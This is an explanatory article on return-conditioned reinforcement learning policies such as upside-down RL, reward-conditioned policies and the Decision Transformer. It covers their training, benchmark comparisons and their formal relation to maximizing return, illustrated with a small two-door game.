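# Return-conditioned policies: systems trained to produce the reward they are asked for

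## Reinforcement learning, return and two uses of reward

A return-conditioned policy is a decision-making program, usually a neural network, that receives a desired amount of reward as one of its inputs. Its designers train it on records of past behaviour, each labelled with the reward that followed. At run time, a user specifies an amount, and the policy chooses actions like those that preceded that amount in the records.

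The idea, which goes by several names, comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing a sequence of actions to collect reward. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) presented it as an inversion of ordinary reinforcement learning. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known version, which is built on the architecture behind GPT-style language models.

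### The vocabulary, in a small game

In an example game, the player makes two moves. The player starts in an entrance and goes through either the left door into a hall, which leaves the score unchanged, or the right door into a cellar, which deducts 1 point. The hall and the cellar each hold a small box and a large box. The player opens one box in that room and collects the points inside, and the game ends. In the hall, the small box holds 2 points and the large box holds 4. In the cellar, the small box holds 3 and the large box holds 9.

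The player's situation (entrance, hall or cellar) is the *state*. What the player does there is an *action*, and the number that comes back after each action is the *reward*, which may be negative. One run through the game is an *episode*, and the total reward over an episode is its *return*. Suppose somebody has kept a record of 80 episodes:

| Route | Rewards | Return | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
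| Left, small box | 0, then 2 | 2 | 30 |
| Left, large box | 0, then 4 | 4 | 30 |
| Right, small box | −1, then 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Right, large box | −1, then 9 | 8 | 10 |

The *return-to-go* is the total reward from the present step to the end of the episode. On the best route it is 8 at the entrance and 9 in the cellar, because a player in the cellar has already taken the penalty for entering. Many writers use "return" for both the return-to-go and the total reward for the whole episode.

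Many also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return-to-go from step t as

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

With γ = 0.9, the best route is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 at the entrance. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, and it favours reaching the reward quickly. In a game of known length, γ can be 1, which gives the plain sum. Chen and colleagues use the plain sum, and Schmidhuber objects to any discounting, arguing that it distorts the real rewards.

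A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced a set of recorded data. In the record above, it went left 60 times out of 80 and chose between the boxes evenly. A behaviour policy can combine several players. For example, one of the test sets Chen and colleagues used for simulated walking robots joins a million time steps from a mediocre policy to a million from an expert one.

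The *value function* V(s) gives the average return-to-go from state s when the player follows a given policy. Under the behaviour policy, the hall has value (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 and the cellar has value (3 + 9) / 2 = 6. Q(s, a) gives the average return-to-go when the player first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. At the entrance, Q is 3 for going left and −1 + 6 = 5 for going right, so the entrance has value ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 5 = 3.5.

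The *advantage* of an action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) describes it as showing whether an action is better or worse than the policy's average action in that state. Going right has an advantage of +1.5, and going left has an advantage of −0.5. All these numbers are specific to the behaviour policy. A player who always opened the large box would get 4 by going left and 8 by going right, so the advantages would change.

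### Copying recorded actions

In supervised learning, a network receives inputs paired with correct answers, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, to make those answers more probable. *Behaviour cloning* applies this to decisions. The input is a recorded state, and the action recorded in that state is treated as the correct answer, whether or not it was a good one.

A network that cloned the 80 episodes perfectly would go left three times in four and open the large box half the time. It would collect 3.5 points on average, the same as the behaviour policy. Behaviour cloning therefore suits records of expert play, which Murphy notes the method assumes. But expert records may not show how to recover from mistakes. ALVINN, a 1988 neural network that steered a van, was trained on human driving. Human drivers stay near the middle of the road, so the records held no examples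 of how to get back from the edge.

*Offline reinforcement learning* is learning from a fixed record, with no chance to try anything out. Unlike behaviour cloning, it aims to do well from mediocre data. This is hard because the record does not show the consequences of actions that nobody took. If the ten episodes with the cellar's large box were missing, the remaining 70 would contain no evidence of the 9 points. A method that estimates values may overestimate the value of an untried action and then choose it because of the error. Several offline methods guard against this by penalising actions that are rare in the data or by lowering their estimated values. Return-conditioned training drew interest partly because its basic form needs no value estimates.

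### Reward as a training signal

Most reinforcement learning uses reward to decide how to change the network. Policy-gradient methods do so directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, lets the current policy play an episode and then, for each step, applies the update

θ ← θ + η · G_t · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

where θ stands for the network's weights and η for a small step size. (With discounting, a further power of γ multiplies the step.) The last factor, the gradient, is the direction in which to move the weights so as to make the chosen action more probable. The return-to-go sets how far to move, and a negative return-to-go reverses the direction.

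Suppose that in the game the policy goes right with probability 25%, a single weight controls this choice through the standard logistic curve, and η is 0.1. If the policy goes right and opens the large box, the return is 8, and one update raises the probability of going right to about 38%.

If the policy had gone left and opened the small box instead, for a return of 2, the update would have made going left slightly *more* probable, because 2 is positive. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, commonly the value of the state. With a baseline of 3.5, a return of 2 becomes −1.5, so the update makes going left less probable. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged and makes individual updates less erratic. It also turns the multiplier into an estimate of the advantage.

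Value-based methods take a less direct route. Q-learning keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action, and after each move it shifts the estimate towards the reward just received plus the best estimate available in the next state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose all the estimates start at zero, with η = 0.5 and γ = 1. If the player takes the best route three times, the estimate for going right becomes −0.5, then 1.5, then about 3.6. It rises as the updates carry the value of the 9 points back from the cellar to the entrance, and it approaches 8 with more repetitions. The player then picks the action with the highest estimate.

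The program doesn't need reward as an input in either method. The REINFORCE policy takes "entrance" as input and outputs probabilities for left and right. After training, the designers could switch off the scoring and the policy would play exactly as before. A Q-network outputs a prediction of how much reward will come, but it isn't given an amount to aim for.

Some policies receive their latest reward along with their other observations. Schmidhuber's network, for example, receives the latest reward as information about what has just happened, and has a separate input for the reward *desired* over the time ahead, which serves as an instruction.

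### Reward as an input

Return-conditioned training uses the same kind of record as behaviour cloning, and the network still learns to predict the recorded action. But the network's input also includes, with each recorded state, the return-to-go that followed in that episode. Murphy describes the procedure as just like behaviour cloning except for this extra condition. Chen and colleagues ran the same network without the return-to-go as a behaviour-cloning baseline for their Atari experiments.

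Set side by side, the three kinds of training push the weights in these directions at each step:

- behaviour cloning: ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)
- REINFORCE: G_t · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)
- return-conditioned training: ∇ log π(a_t | s_t, G_t)

In REINFORCE the return-to-go is a multiplier that stands outside the policy. In return-conditioned training it has moved inside the bracket, next to the state, and nothing multiplies the gradient any more. An episode that earned 2 points is as good a lesson as one that earned 8, since each shows correctly how a player gets the number on its label. (Reward still affects the weights, because different labels would have produced a different network. It does so as part of the data, without marking any action as one to repeat or avoid.)

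A network that fitted the 80 episodes perfectly would play differently depending on the return requested. With a request for 8, it would always go right at the entrance, because all ten episodes that earned 8 began that way. With 4, it would always go left. With 2, it would go left three times in four, because 30 of the 40 episodes with that return began on the left and 10 on the right. The user could get the route worth 8 by requesting 8, even though no update favoured that route and the behaviour policy took it in only one game in eight.

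The same number thus has two uses. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) describes return-to-go as a feature that distinguishes better from worse episodes during training, and afterwards as a target the user can adjust. During training it describes what has already happened, but at run time the user supplies it in advance, so it may turn out false. The requested amount is usually called the *target return*, and the amount the policy then collects is the *achieved return*. In the small game the two agree for every return in the table. They may differ in games with dice, or when the user asks for 20.

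Goal-conditioned policies, written π(a | s, g), already took their task as an input. The input g describes a goal, such as a place to reach, so one network can be used for many destinations. Schmidhuber had worked with extra goal inputs since 1990. Unlike a destination, a target return specifies only a score, not a particular state of the world, and the policy could reach that score in different ways.

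### Whether the request is a goal

Textbooks commonly describe reward as the agent's goal. Murphy, for example, defines the agent's aim as choosing a policy that maximizes expected reward. Murphy also cites Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of some reward, but adds that whether this is true depends on what one means by those words.

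Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), challenged the textbook picture in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argued that trained agents will not in general come to pursue reward for its own sake, because reward affects them only by changing the network to strengthen the computations that led to the reward. A note added in September 2023 limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that work without a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE.

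A return-conditioned policy looks like an exception because it receives the requested amount of reward as an input at every step, and changing that amount from 4 to 8 makes it go through the other door. But when asked for 2, the same network goes to a small box even though it could have had 8, which we wouldn't expect from a system that pursues reward. If the policy has a goal at all, it might be to get reward, to match the requested number, or just to continue the record in the most likely way.

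## How a return-conditioned policy is trained and run

To build a return-conditioned policy, designers need a set of recorded episodes and a network that can predict actions. They first label every recorded step with its return-to-go. In the small game of two doors and four boxes, the episode in which the player goes right and opens the large box has rewards of −1 and 9, so it supplies two training examples:

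- at the entrance, with return-to-go 8, go right
- in the cellar, with return-to-go 9, open the large box

The 80 recorded episodes supply 160 examples. For each one, the network takes the state and the return-to-go as inputs and outputs a probability for every available action. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(a_t | s_t, G_t)

where the sum runs over all N examples. If the network gives "right" a probability of 25% at the entrance with label 8, that example adds 1.39 to the sum. At 90% it adds only 0.11. The loss cannot always reach zero. At the entrance with label 2, where the best prediction is 75% left and 25% right, the average loss is still 0.56.

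Robots' actions are usually continuous quantities, such as the torque on a joint, so designers often train the network to minimize the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. The network then outputs the average of the recorded actions for a given state and label. This average can be a bad action when the recorded actions differ. For example, if the robot steered left around an obstacle in half of the records and right in the other half, the average action would steer it straight into the obstacle.

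### A request, step by step

At run time nobody knows the return-to-go yet, so the user supplies a target return in its place. The program then repeats three operations until the episode ends. It feeds the current state and target to the network, carries out the action that the network selects, and subtracts the reward received from the target. A request for 8 runs like this:

| Step | State | Target | Action | Reward | New target |
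|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | entrance | 8 | right | −1 | 8 − (−1) = 9 |
| 2 | cellar | 9 | large box | 9 | 9 − 9 = 0 |

The subtraction keeps the input consistent with the training labels. Every recorded return-to-go in the cellar is either 3 or 9, so a program that left the target at 8 would give the network a number it had never received there. With a request for 2, the policy may go either way and will collect 2 points. If it goes left, the target stays at 2 and the policy opens the hall's small box. If it goes right, the target rises to 3 and the policy opens the cellar's small box.

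Negative rewards can raise the target return above anything achievable. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, encountered this problem in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. During evaluation, they capped the target at an estimate of the highest possible return.

### Upside-down reinforcement learning

Schmidhuber's version adds a number of steps to the request. A command has the form "get this much reward in this many steps", and the network takes both numbers as inputs. A toy example from Srivastava and colleagues shows why the number of steps matters. Action A earns 2 points and leads to a state where the only move loses 1 point. Action B earns 1 point and ends the episode. B satisfies "get 1 point in one step", and A satisfies "get 1 point in two steps". Without the number of steps, both actions would satisfy a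 request for 1 point.

In a world this small, the designers could do without a network and simply count:

B(a | s, d, h) = N_a(s, d, h) / N(s, d, h)

Here N is the number of recorded stretches that start in state s, last h steps and earn d points, and N_a is the number of those that begin with action a. In larger worlds, most combinations of state, return and time never occur in the record, so a learned function has to generalize to them from the ones that do. The function can be a neural network, but *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) also allows a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees.

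Any stretch of an episode can serve as a training example, because its length and reward are both recorded. Schmidhuber calculates that a single run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million such examples. Srivastava and colleagues used only stretches that run to the end of an episode, because they wanted to control the total reward up to that point and because this leaves the network fewer kinds of command to learn. The restriction discards most of the possible examples.

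Schmidhuber also proposed commands for *more than* a given reward. To train these, the designers add an on/off input that signals "more than" and label a recorded stretch with, say, half or three quarters of the reward it earned. *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested commands for more than, less than or exactly a given return, and found that they could be learned in two simple tasks, choosing among six payoffs and balancing a pole on a cart.

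Upside-down reinforcement learning also collects its own data. The loop that Srivastava and colleagues used works as follows:

1. Play some episodes with random actions and store them.
2. Train the network on the stored episodes.
3. Pick out the stored episodes with the highest returns. Set the time allowed to their average length, and draw a desired return between their mean and one standard deviation above it.
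4. Play new episodes with these commands, add them to the store, keep only the best, and go back to step 2.

If the best episodes average 200 points with a standard deviation of 20, the program requests between 200 and 220. The policy samples its actions from the probabilities it outputs and generalizes to requests it has not seen, so some new episodes score higher than the old ones. Those episodes raise the next round of requests. Since the loss does not favour high returns, the improvement comes entirely from which episodes the program keeps and which returns it requests. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) warns that this loop may not converge when outcomes are partly random.

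Keeping only the best episodes means that the network trains on low returns only early on, so it may later fail to produce them on request. In LunarLander, though, the returns that one trained agent achieved correlated at about 0.98 with those requested.

Srivastava and colleagues compared upside-down reinforcement learning with standard algorithms on four tasks, with 20 training runs each. In LunarLander it did about as well as a deep Q-network but worse than A2C, a policy-gradient method that also learns a value function. It beat both in TakeCover, a task built on the game Doom. On a simulated swimmer it beat two policy-gradient methods, TRPO and PPO, but it learned to balance a double pendulum much more slowly than the standard algorithms, and some runs failed. The team then withheld all reward until the last step of each episode. The standard algorithms became unstable, slowed down or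 failed, while upside-down reinforcement learning kept much of its performance. Its labels cover the rest of the episode, so it doesn't need to pass value back one step at a time.

### Reward-conditioned policies

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, developed a very similar method at the same time. Despite the name, the extra input is a return or an advantage. They derived the method from a standard problem: raise the average return without moving far from the behaviour policy μ. For an episode τ with return Z, the solution is

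p\*(τ, Z) ∝ p_μ(τ, Z) · exp(Z/β)

where a larger β keeps the new policy closer to the old one. This splits into two parts:

- p\*(τ | Z) ∝ p_μ(τ | Z)
- p\*(Z) ∝ p_μ(Z) · exp(Z/β)

Therefore, among episodes with the same return, the new policy should behave exactly as the old one did, which supervised training achieves. All the improvement comes from requesting high returns more often. In the small game, returns of 2, 4 and 8 occur in 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the recorded episodes. Under the formula with β = 2, the program would request them about 12%, 25% and 62% of the time, raising the average return from 3.5 points to 6.2.

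Kumar and colleagues drew their targets from a bell curve that moved upwards as better episodes arrived. Their return-based version drew one target per episode and kept it fixed, although in training each step was labelled with the rewards still to come. Srivastava and colleagues noted that this version's training and evaluation may be inconsistent.

The advantage-based version labels each step with its return-to-go minus the estimated value of the state. The cellar has a value of 6 under the behaviour policy, so its large box gets the label +3 and its small box −3. Estimating values requires a second network, which makes the method more complicated, but the advantage-based version did much better than the return-based version on all four test tasks. It beat TRPO and did at least as well as PPO, though the best reinforcement learning algorithms did better. When trained on a fixed dataset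 from a mediocre policy, the advantage-based version improved on the data, while the return-based version did about as well as ordinary behaviour cloning.

Srivastava and colleagues, like Kumar and colleagues, found that a network can fit much of the data from the state alone and make little use of the request. Srivastava's team got very inconsistent results when they fed in the request as another input alongside the state. Both teams did better with designs in which the request multiplies signals inside the network.

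### The Decision Transformer

Chen and colleagues approached the problem as sequence modelling, the way a language model approaches text. A transformer reads a sequence of items, called tokens, and at each position computes a weighted mixture of information from the others. The Decision Transformer's sequence has three tokens per time step, in the order return-to-go, state, action:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

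For the best route in the small game, the sequence is 8, entrance, right, 9, cellar, large box. A mask prevents each position from using later ones, so at the token "entrance" the network can use only the 8 and the state, not the action it must predict. At "cellar" it can use all five tokens up to that point. A final layer, the action head, turns the output at each state token into a prediction of the next action.

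A separate layer converts each type of token into a vector of fixed size, and a small image-processing network handles video game screens. The designers also add a learned vector for the time step, which the step's three tokens share. The network receives only the last K steps, or 3K tokens. K was 20 for the walking robots and 30 or 50 for Atari games. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from also training the network to predict states and returns.

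The loss and the run-time subtraction are the same as before. The main change is that the network has access to recent history. Without that history (K = 1), its Atari scores fell from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong. Chen and colleagues suggest that past actions help the network identify which of the many policies in the data it is continuing.

### The Decision Transformer's tests in 2021

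The simplest test used a fixed network of 20 points, where each step before the goal lowered the return by 1. The training data were 1,000 random walks of ten steps. To generate its own targets, the model predicted how likely each return was, and the designers weighted these probabilities heavily toward short paths before choosing one. The resulting paths were close to the shortest possible. About 16% of them did not appear in any single recorded walk, so the model had joined pieces of different walks, which researchers call *stitching*. *Multi-Environment Pretraining Enables Transfer to Action Limited Datasets* (2022) describes a similar variant that predicts a range of returns and picks an optimistic one, so the user does not have to supply a target.

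For Atari, Chen and colleagues trained on 500,000 steps, 1% of the experience that a Q-learning program had gathered while learning to play. Their main rival was conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the data. They also cloned only the best 10% of the data, to find out whether the Decision Transformer was doing anything more than imitating good episodes. On the scale that Chen and colleagues used, random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100:

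| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | Cloning all data | Cloning the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.1 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

These are averages of only three training runs, and the Breakout scores varied widely, but the gap between the first and last columns is large. With so little data, discarding 90% of it left too few examples to learn from, whereas the Decision Transformer could also use the poor episodes.

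The walking-robot data came from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Chen and colleagues used three datasets for each of three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker): one from a mediocre policy, one from that policy's training history, and one that mixed mediocre and expert play. On a scale where an expert scores 100, they reported averages over the nine datasets of 74.7 for the Decision Transformer, 63.9 for conservative Q-learning and 46.4 for behaviour cloning. When they added a fourth task and left out the expert mixtures, behaviour cloning on the best 10% of the data averaged 56.7 and the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1.

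The Key-to-Door task tested whether a method could link an early action to a late reward. The agent passes through three rooms and earns a reward at the door in the last one, but only if it picked up a key in the first. After training on 10,000 episodes of random actions, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and conservative Q-learning 13.3%. Cloning only the successful episodes led to a 95.1% success rate. A related test moved all of Hopper's reward to the end of the episode. On the dataset with expert play, conservative Q-learning's score dropped from 111.0 to 9.0, while the Decision Transformer's barely changed, from 107.6 to 107.3.

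Return-conditioned policies and filtered cloning both have an advantage over Q-learning in these tests. Both methods evaluate an action by the outcome of the whole episode, without having to carry value estimates back through many steps.

### RvS: the same idea with a plain network

In *RvS* (reinforcement learning via supervised learning), Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) examined which parts of such methods were necessary. They used an ordinary network with two hidden layers and no memory of earlier steps, and gave it the label and the state together as input. The label was the average future reward per step in one version and a state to reach in the other.

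Their comparison also corrected the D4RL result. The published scores for conservative Q-learning came from an older release of the datasets with known faults, so Emmons and colleagues reran it on the newer release. Averages over the nine walking datasets, calculated from their scores, look quite different from the 2021 figures:

| Method | Chen and colleagues | Emmons and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
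| Conservative Q-learning | 63.9 | 80.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| Cloning the best 10% | not given | 74.0 |
| RvS with reward label | not given | 71.7 |
| Cloning all data | 46.4 | 51.9 |

Q-learning performed better when trained on the same data. The plain network came within 3 points of the transformer, which suggests that the label contributed more than the architecture on these tasks. Making the plain network's layers wider than usual tended to help, probably because one network had to represent both good and bad behaviour. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

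The choice of label mattered much more in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. Using the same plain network, RvS averaged 25.6 with a reward label and 53.5 with the goal's location as the label. The Decision Transformer averaged 19.8 with a reward label, and cloning only the successful episodes averaged 41.4. In a simulated kitchen, the reward label failed almost completely, scoring 1.0, compared with 54.0 for a goal label and 51.5 for cloning all the episodes.

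### The Online Decision Transformer

The Decision Transformer learns from a fixed record of episodes. *Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) adds a second stage in which the model gathers new experience, much as upside-down reinforcement learning does. After ordinary training on the record, the model fills a store with the highest-return recorded episodes. It then plays an episode with a deliberately high requested return, twice that of an expert, and replaces the oldest episode in the store with the new one. After 300 training updates, it plays another episode.

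The new episode usually earns less than requested. Before training on it, the program replaces the requested returns with the returns that actually followed, a step called *hindsight return relabelling*. If the requested return was 8 and the episode earned 4, it becomes a correct example of how to earn 4. Without relabelling, performance on Hopper quickly levelled off at a poor score.

Zheng and colleagues' other major change was to make the network output a probability distribution over possible actions. The original network outputs a single action for a robot, so it rarely tries anything new. A constraint on its entropy, a measure of randomness, keeps the distribution from narrowing too far. Training still uses a supervised loss.

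After 200,000 steps of new experience, the Online Decision Transformer's average score over eight walking datasets rose from 69.4 to 75.6, with more than half of the gain coming from a single Hopper dataset. Implicit Q-learning, a strong value-based method, rose from 74.0 to 74.7. Before the extra training, requesting a higher return produced one, up to a limit. Afterwards, the Hopper policy earned nearly the same return for most requests, so users had mostly lost the ability to get a lower return by requesting one.

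### How the method compares in 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons have been less favourable to the Decision Transformer. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested it on tasks with rare rewards, where its supporters saw its main strength. In the nine walking datasets, they moved each episode's reward to the last step. A plain network trained to imitate the best 10% of episodes averaged 78.2, against 75.4 for the Decision Transformer, and scored higher on seven of the nine datasets. In two robot-arm tasks, the plain network succeeded 89% of the time, against 86%. It had about half as many parameters and trained in a third of the time.

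The averages on the walking tasks vary by about 6 points between training runs, so the results are better evidence that the two methods perform equally well than that cloning is better. A tie still counts against the more complicated method. Omori and colleagues' explanation is that when the only reward comes at the end, the return-to-go does little more than mark episodes as good or bad, which a filter also does. The Decision Transformer did benefit from the bad episodes, since its average fell to 72.9 when they trained it on the filtered data alone.

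They did not test tasks with frequent rewards. They cite an earlier comparison in which conservative Q-learning beat the Decision Transformer on the walking datasets with frequent rewards but lost to it on robot-arm data. The evidence for return-conditioned training over filtering therefore comes mainly from settings like the Atari test, where there are too few good episodes to learn from those alone.

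Work on the online stage has moved back towards ordinary reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) added updates from a value-based method to the supervised loss. Luo and Zhu (2026) summarize the reasoning in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*. To improve on poor data, a policy needs to learn how its actions affect the return, but supervised training teaches it how to adjust its actions to the requested return.

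Luo and Zhu dropped the supervised loss from the online stage altogether and used GRPO, a policy-gradient method common in training language models. To do so they had to remove hindsight relabelling. GRPO compares the new probability of an action with the probability it had when the policy chose it:

π_new(a | s, g) / π_old(a | s, g)

Suppose the program requests 8, the policy goes left, an action to which it gave a probability of 2%, and the episode earns 4. If the program relabels the episode with 4, the old probability in the formula becomes nearly 100%, because the policy almost always goes left when asked for 4. The ratio is then wrong by a factor of about 50, and training becomes unstable. The method that keeps the requested number outperformed earlier online versions of the Decision Transformer. But the number in the input no longer has to match what the episode earned, and the updates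 favour whatever earns more.

### Inputs that resemble a target return

Three other kinds of input are easy to confuse with a target return, partly because the names overlap.

Some policies observe the rewards they have already received, which the user cannot choose. The model in *Multi-Environment Pretraining Enables Transfer to Action Limited Datasets* takes past rewards and the return-to-go as separate inputs. The Decision Transformer has no input for past rewards, but it can recover them from the targets in its context. For example, if the target goes from 8 to 9, the last reward was −1.

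Designers can train a goal-conditioned policy with the same hindsight trick, labelling each step with a state that the episode later visited. The maze results show that conditioning on a location can work much better than conditioning on a return. But someone has to know which state is worth reaching, while return labels can be computed from the recorded rewards alone.

A policy may also take a description of the reward function, the rule that assigns points. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule as r_ψ, where ψ sets the weights of components such as speed and energy use. The agent gathers experience under its main rule. In training, the program recalculates the rewards of stored steps under other rules and gives the agent the matching ψ as an input. On 23 control tasks, this improved performance under the main rule by about 10%. In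 the small game, ψ might multiply the cellar's penalty by ten, which would make left the best route. Unlike the other policies in this section, this agent learns from value estimates and is trained to collect as much reward as possible under whichever rule it receives, with no input for how much to collect.

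## How matching a requested return differs from maximizing return

When a user requests a high return, a return-conditioned network imitates the training episodes that ended with that return instead of searching for the best action. How much this differs from maximizing return depends on which return the user requests, how often the training episodes reached it, and whether the policy's own results become new training data.

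### The formula for a perfectly trained policy

The training loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the action frequencies in the training data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the policy therefore outputs P(a | s, g), the fraction of recorded visits to state s leading to return-to-go g in which action a was taken.

Let β(a | s) be the behaviour policy (not the temperature that β stood for in Kumar and colleagues' formula). Let P(g | s, a) be the probability of getting g after taking action a in state s and then following the behaviour policy. There are two ways to write the probability that a player in state s both takes action a and gets g:

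P(g | s) · P(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a)

Dividing by P(g | s) gives the return-conditioned policy:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

This is Bayes' rule. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues describe the result as the behaviour policy reweighted by the distribution of future returns in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022). In the small game, the behaviour policy goes left ¾ of the time, half of the left-hand episodes earn 2 points, and half of all episodes earn 2 points. When asked for 2 points, the return-conditioned policy therefore goes left with probability (¾ × ½) / ½ = ¾, which matches the direct count.

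The formula does not favour a large g over a small one. An action the behaviour policy never takes keeps a probability of zero. Since P(g | s, a) cannot exceed 1, requesting g can multiply an action's probability by at most 1 / P(g | s). An action can therefore become at most twice as likely if half of past episodes earned the requested return, and at most a hundred times as likely if one in a hundred did. If none did, the formula divides zero by zero, and the network's behaviour depends on how it generalizes.

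### One decision under different requests

Suppose that past players faced a single choice with no element of chance. They chose A, which returns 10, 1% of the time. They chose B, which returns 6, 29% of the time, and C, which returns 2, the remaining 70%. Different ways of using this record produce quite different policies:

| Rule | A (10) | B (6) | C (2) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
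| Copy past behaviour | 1% | 29% | 70% | 3.2 |
| Request exactly 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| Request exactly 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2 |
| Request at least 6 | 3.3% | 96.7% | 0% | 6.1 |
| Weight by return | 3.1% | 53.7% | 43.2% | 4.4 |
| Weight by exp(return) | 64.3% | 34.2% | 1.5% | 8.5 |
| Maximize return | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 |

Requesting exactly 10 gives the same behaviour as maximizing, but the same network chooses C every time when asked for 2. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove more generally that, in a game without chance, requesting the best possible return produces an optimal policy if that return occurs in the data. The user still has to know that 10 is the best return. If an untried option D returned 12, a learner free to experiment could find it, while the policy asked for 10 would go on choosing A.

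Both A and B satisfy a request for at least 6. The condition removes C but leaves the ratio of A to B at 1 to 29. The average return is barely above the threshold because past players rarely did better. A quantilizer, a proposed alternative to a maximizer, likewise samples from the top fraction of a baseline's behaviour. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limitation: when engineers turn a graded reward into a single pass mark, the objective doesn't favour improvement beyond it.

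Their remedy is to maximize the average logarithm of the probability of exceeding a threshold, with the threshold drawn uniformly from the whole range of rewards. At each threshold, the update is the average gradient over the attempts that exceed it. In the example, thresholds between 6 and 10 make up 40% of the range from 0 to 10, and only A exceeds them. A policy that imitated the choices that beat a randomly drawn threshold would choose A about 42% of the time, B 44% and C 14%, for an average return of 7.1.

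Exponential weighting multiplies each past probability by exp(return) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This is the rule used in Kumar and colleagues' reward-conditioned policies, with the temperature set to 1. It raises A's probability relative to B's by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which more than makes up for A having been 29 times rarer. The outcome depends heavily on the units of return. Dividing all the returns by 4 would lower A's share from 64% to 5%, while multiplying them by 10 would make the policy choose A almost every time. Exact and threshold requests do not have this problem, since the designers can convert the request to the new units.

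### Success conditioning as a limited form of optimization

Developers often care about success or failure, not an exact return. They collect episodes, keep the successful ones and train the policy to imitate them. Language-model developers do this when they sample many answers, keep the correct ones and fine-tune the model on those. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) identifies the optimization problem this procedure solves.

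Here Q(s, a), V(s) and the advantage A(s, a) refer to the behaviour policy's probability of eventual success instead of its average return. With "success" in place of g, Bayes' rule becomes

π₊(a | s) = β(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s) = β(a | s) · (1 + A(s, a) / V(s))

If an action's success rate is 20% above the average in its state, the new policy takes it 20% more often.

The same formula applies to graded returns. Russo scales them to between 0 and 1 and treats each episode as a success with probability equal to its scaled return. In the example, A would always count as a success, B 60% of the time and C 20% of the time. Imitating the successes then gives the "weight by return" policy in the table. This policy improves the average return, but much less than requesting a return of exactly 10 does.

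Russo's main theorem connects success conditioning to trust-region methods such as TRPO, one of the algorithms that earlier tests compared with upside-down reinforcement learning. These methods estimate how good each action is under the current policy. The estimates become unreliable as the policy changes, so the methods look for the best policy within a limited distance of the current one. Success conditioning exactly solves this problem:

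maximize Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a | s) A(s, a)

subject to Σ_s d₊(s) χ²(s) ≤ Σ_s d₊(s) I(s)

The terms mean the following:

- d(s) is the average number of visits to state s per episode under the behaviour policy, and d₊(s) is the same average over successful episodes only.
- The expression to maximize is an estimate of the improvement. It adds up the advantages of the new policy's actions in the states that the *old* policy visits.
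- χ²(s) is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how much the policy changes in state s. It equals Σ_a β(a | s) · (π(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1)².
- I(s) is what Russo calls *action-influence*: the variance of Q across the behaviour policy's actions, divided by the square of its average. It is high when the choice of action makes a large difference to the chance of success.

Under success conditioning, the data determine the size of the permitted change through the action-influence, whereas the engineer sets it in ordinary trust-region methods. For a change of a given size, the estimated improvement is greatest when each action's relative change, π/β − 1, is proportional to A/V. Success conditioning makes the relative change equal to A/V, so it achieves the greatest estimated improvement for a change of that size, and the size of the change exactly equals the limit.

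At every state, the relative improvement (the average advantage of the new policy's actions divided by V) then equals both the policy change χ² and the action-influence. The "weight by return" policy raises the average return by 35.7%, from 3.24 to about 4.40. The variance of the returns divided by the square of their average is 3.74 / 10.50 = 0.357. The χ² terms for A, B and C are 0.044, 0.210 and 0.103, which also add up to 0.357.

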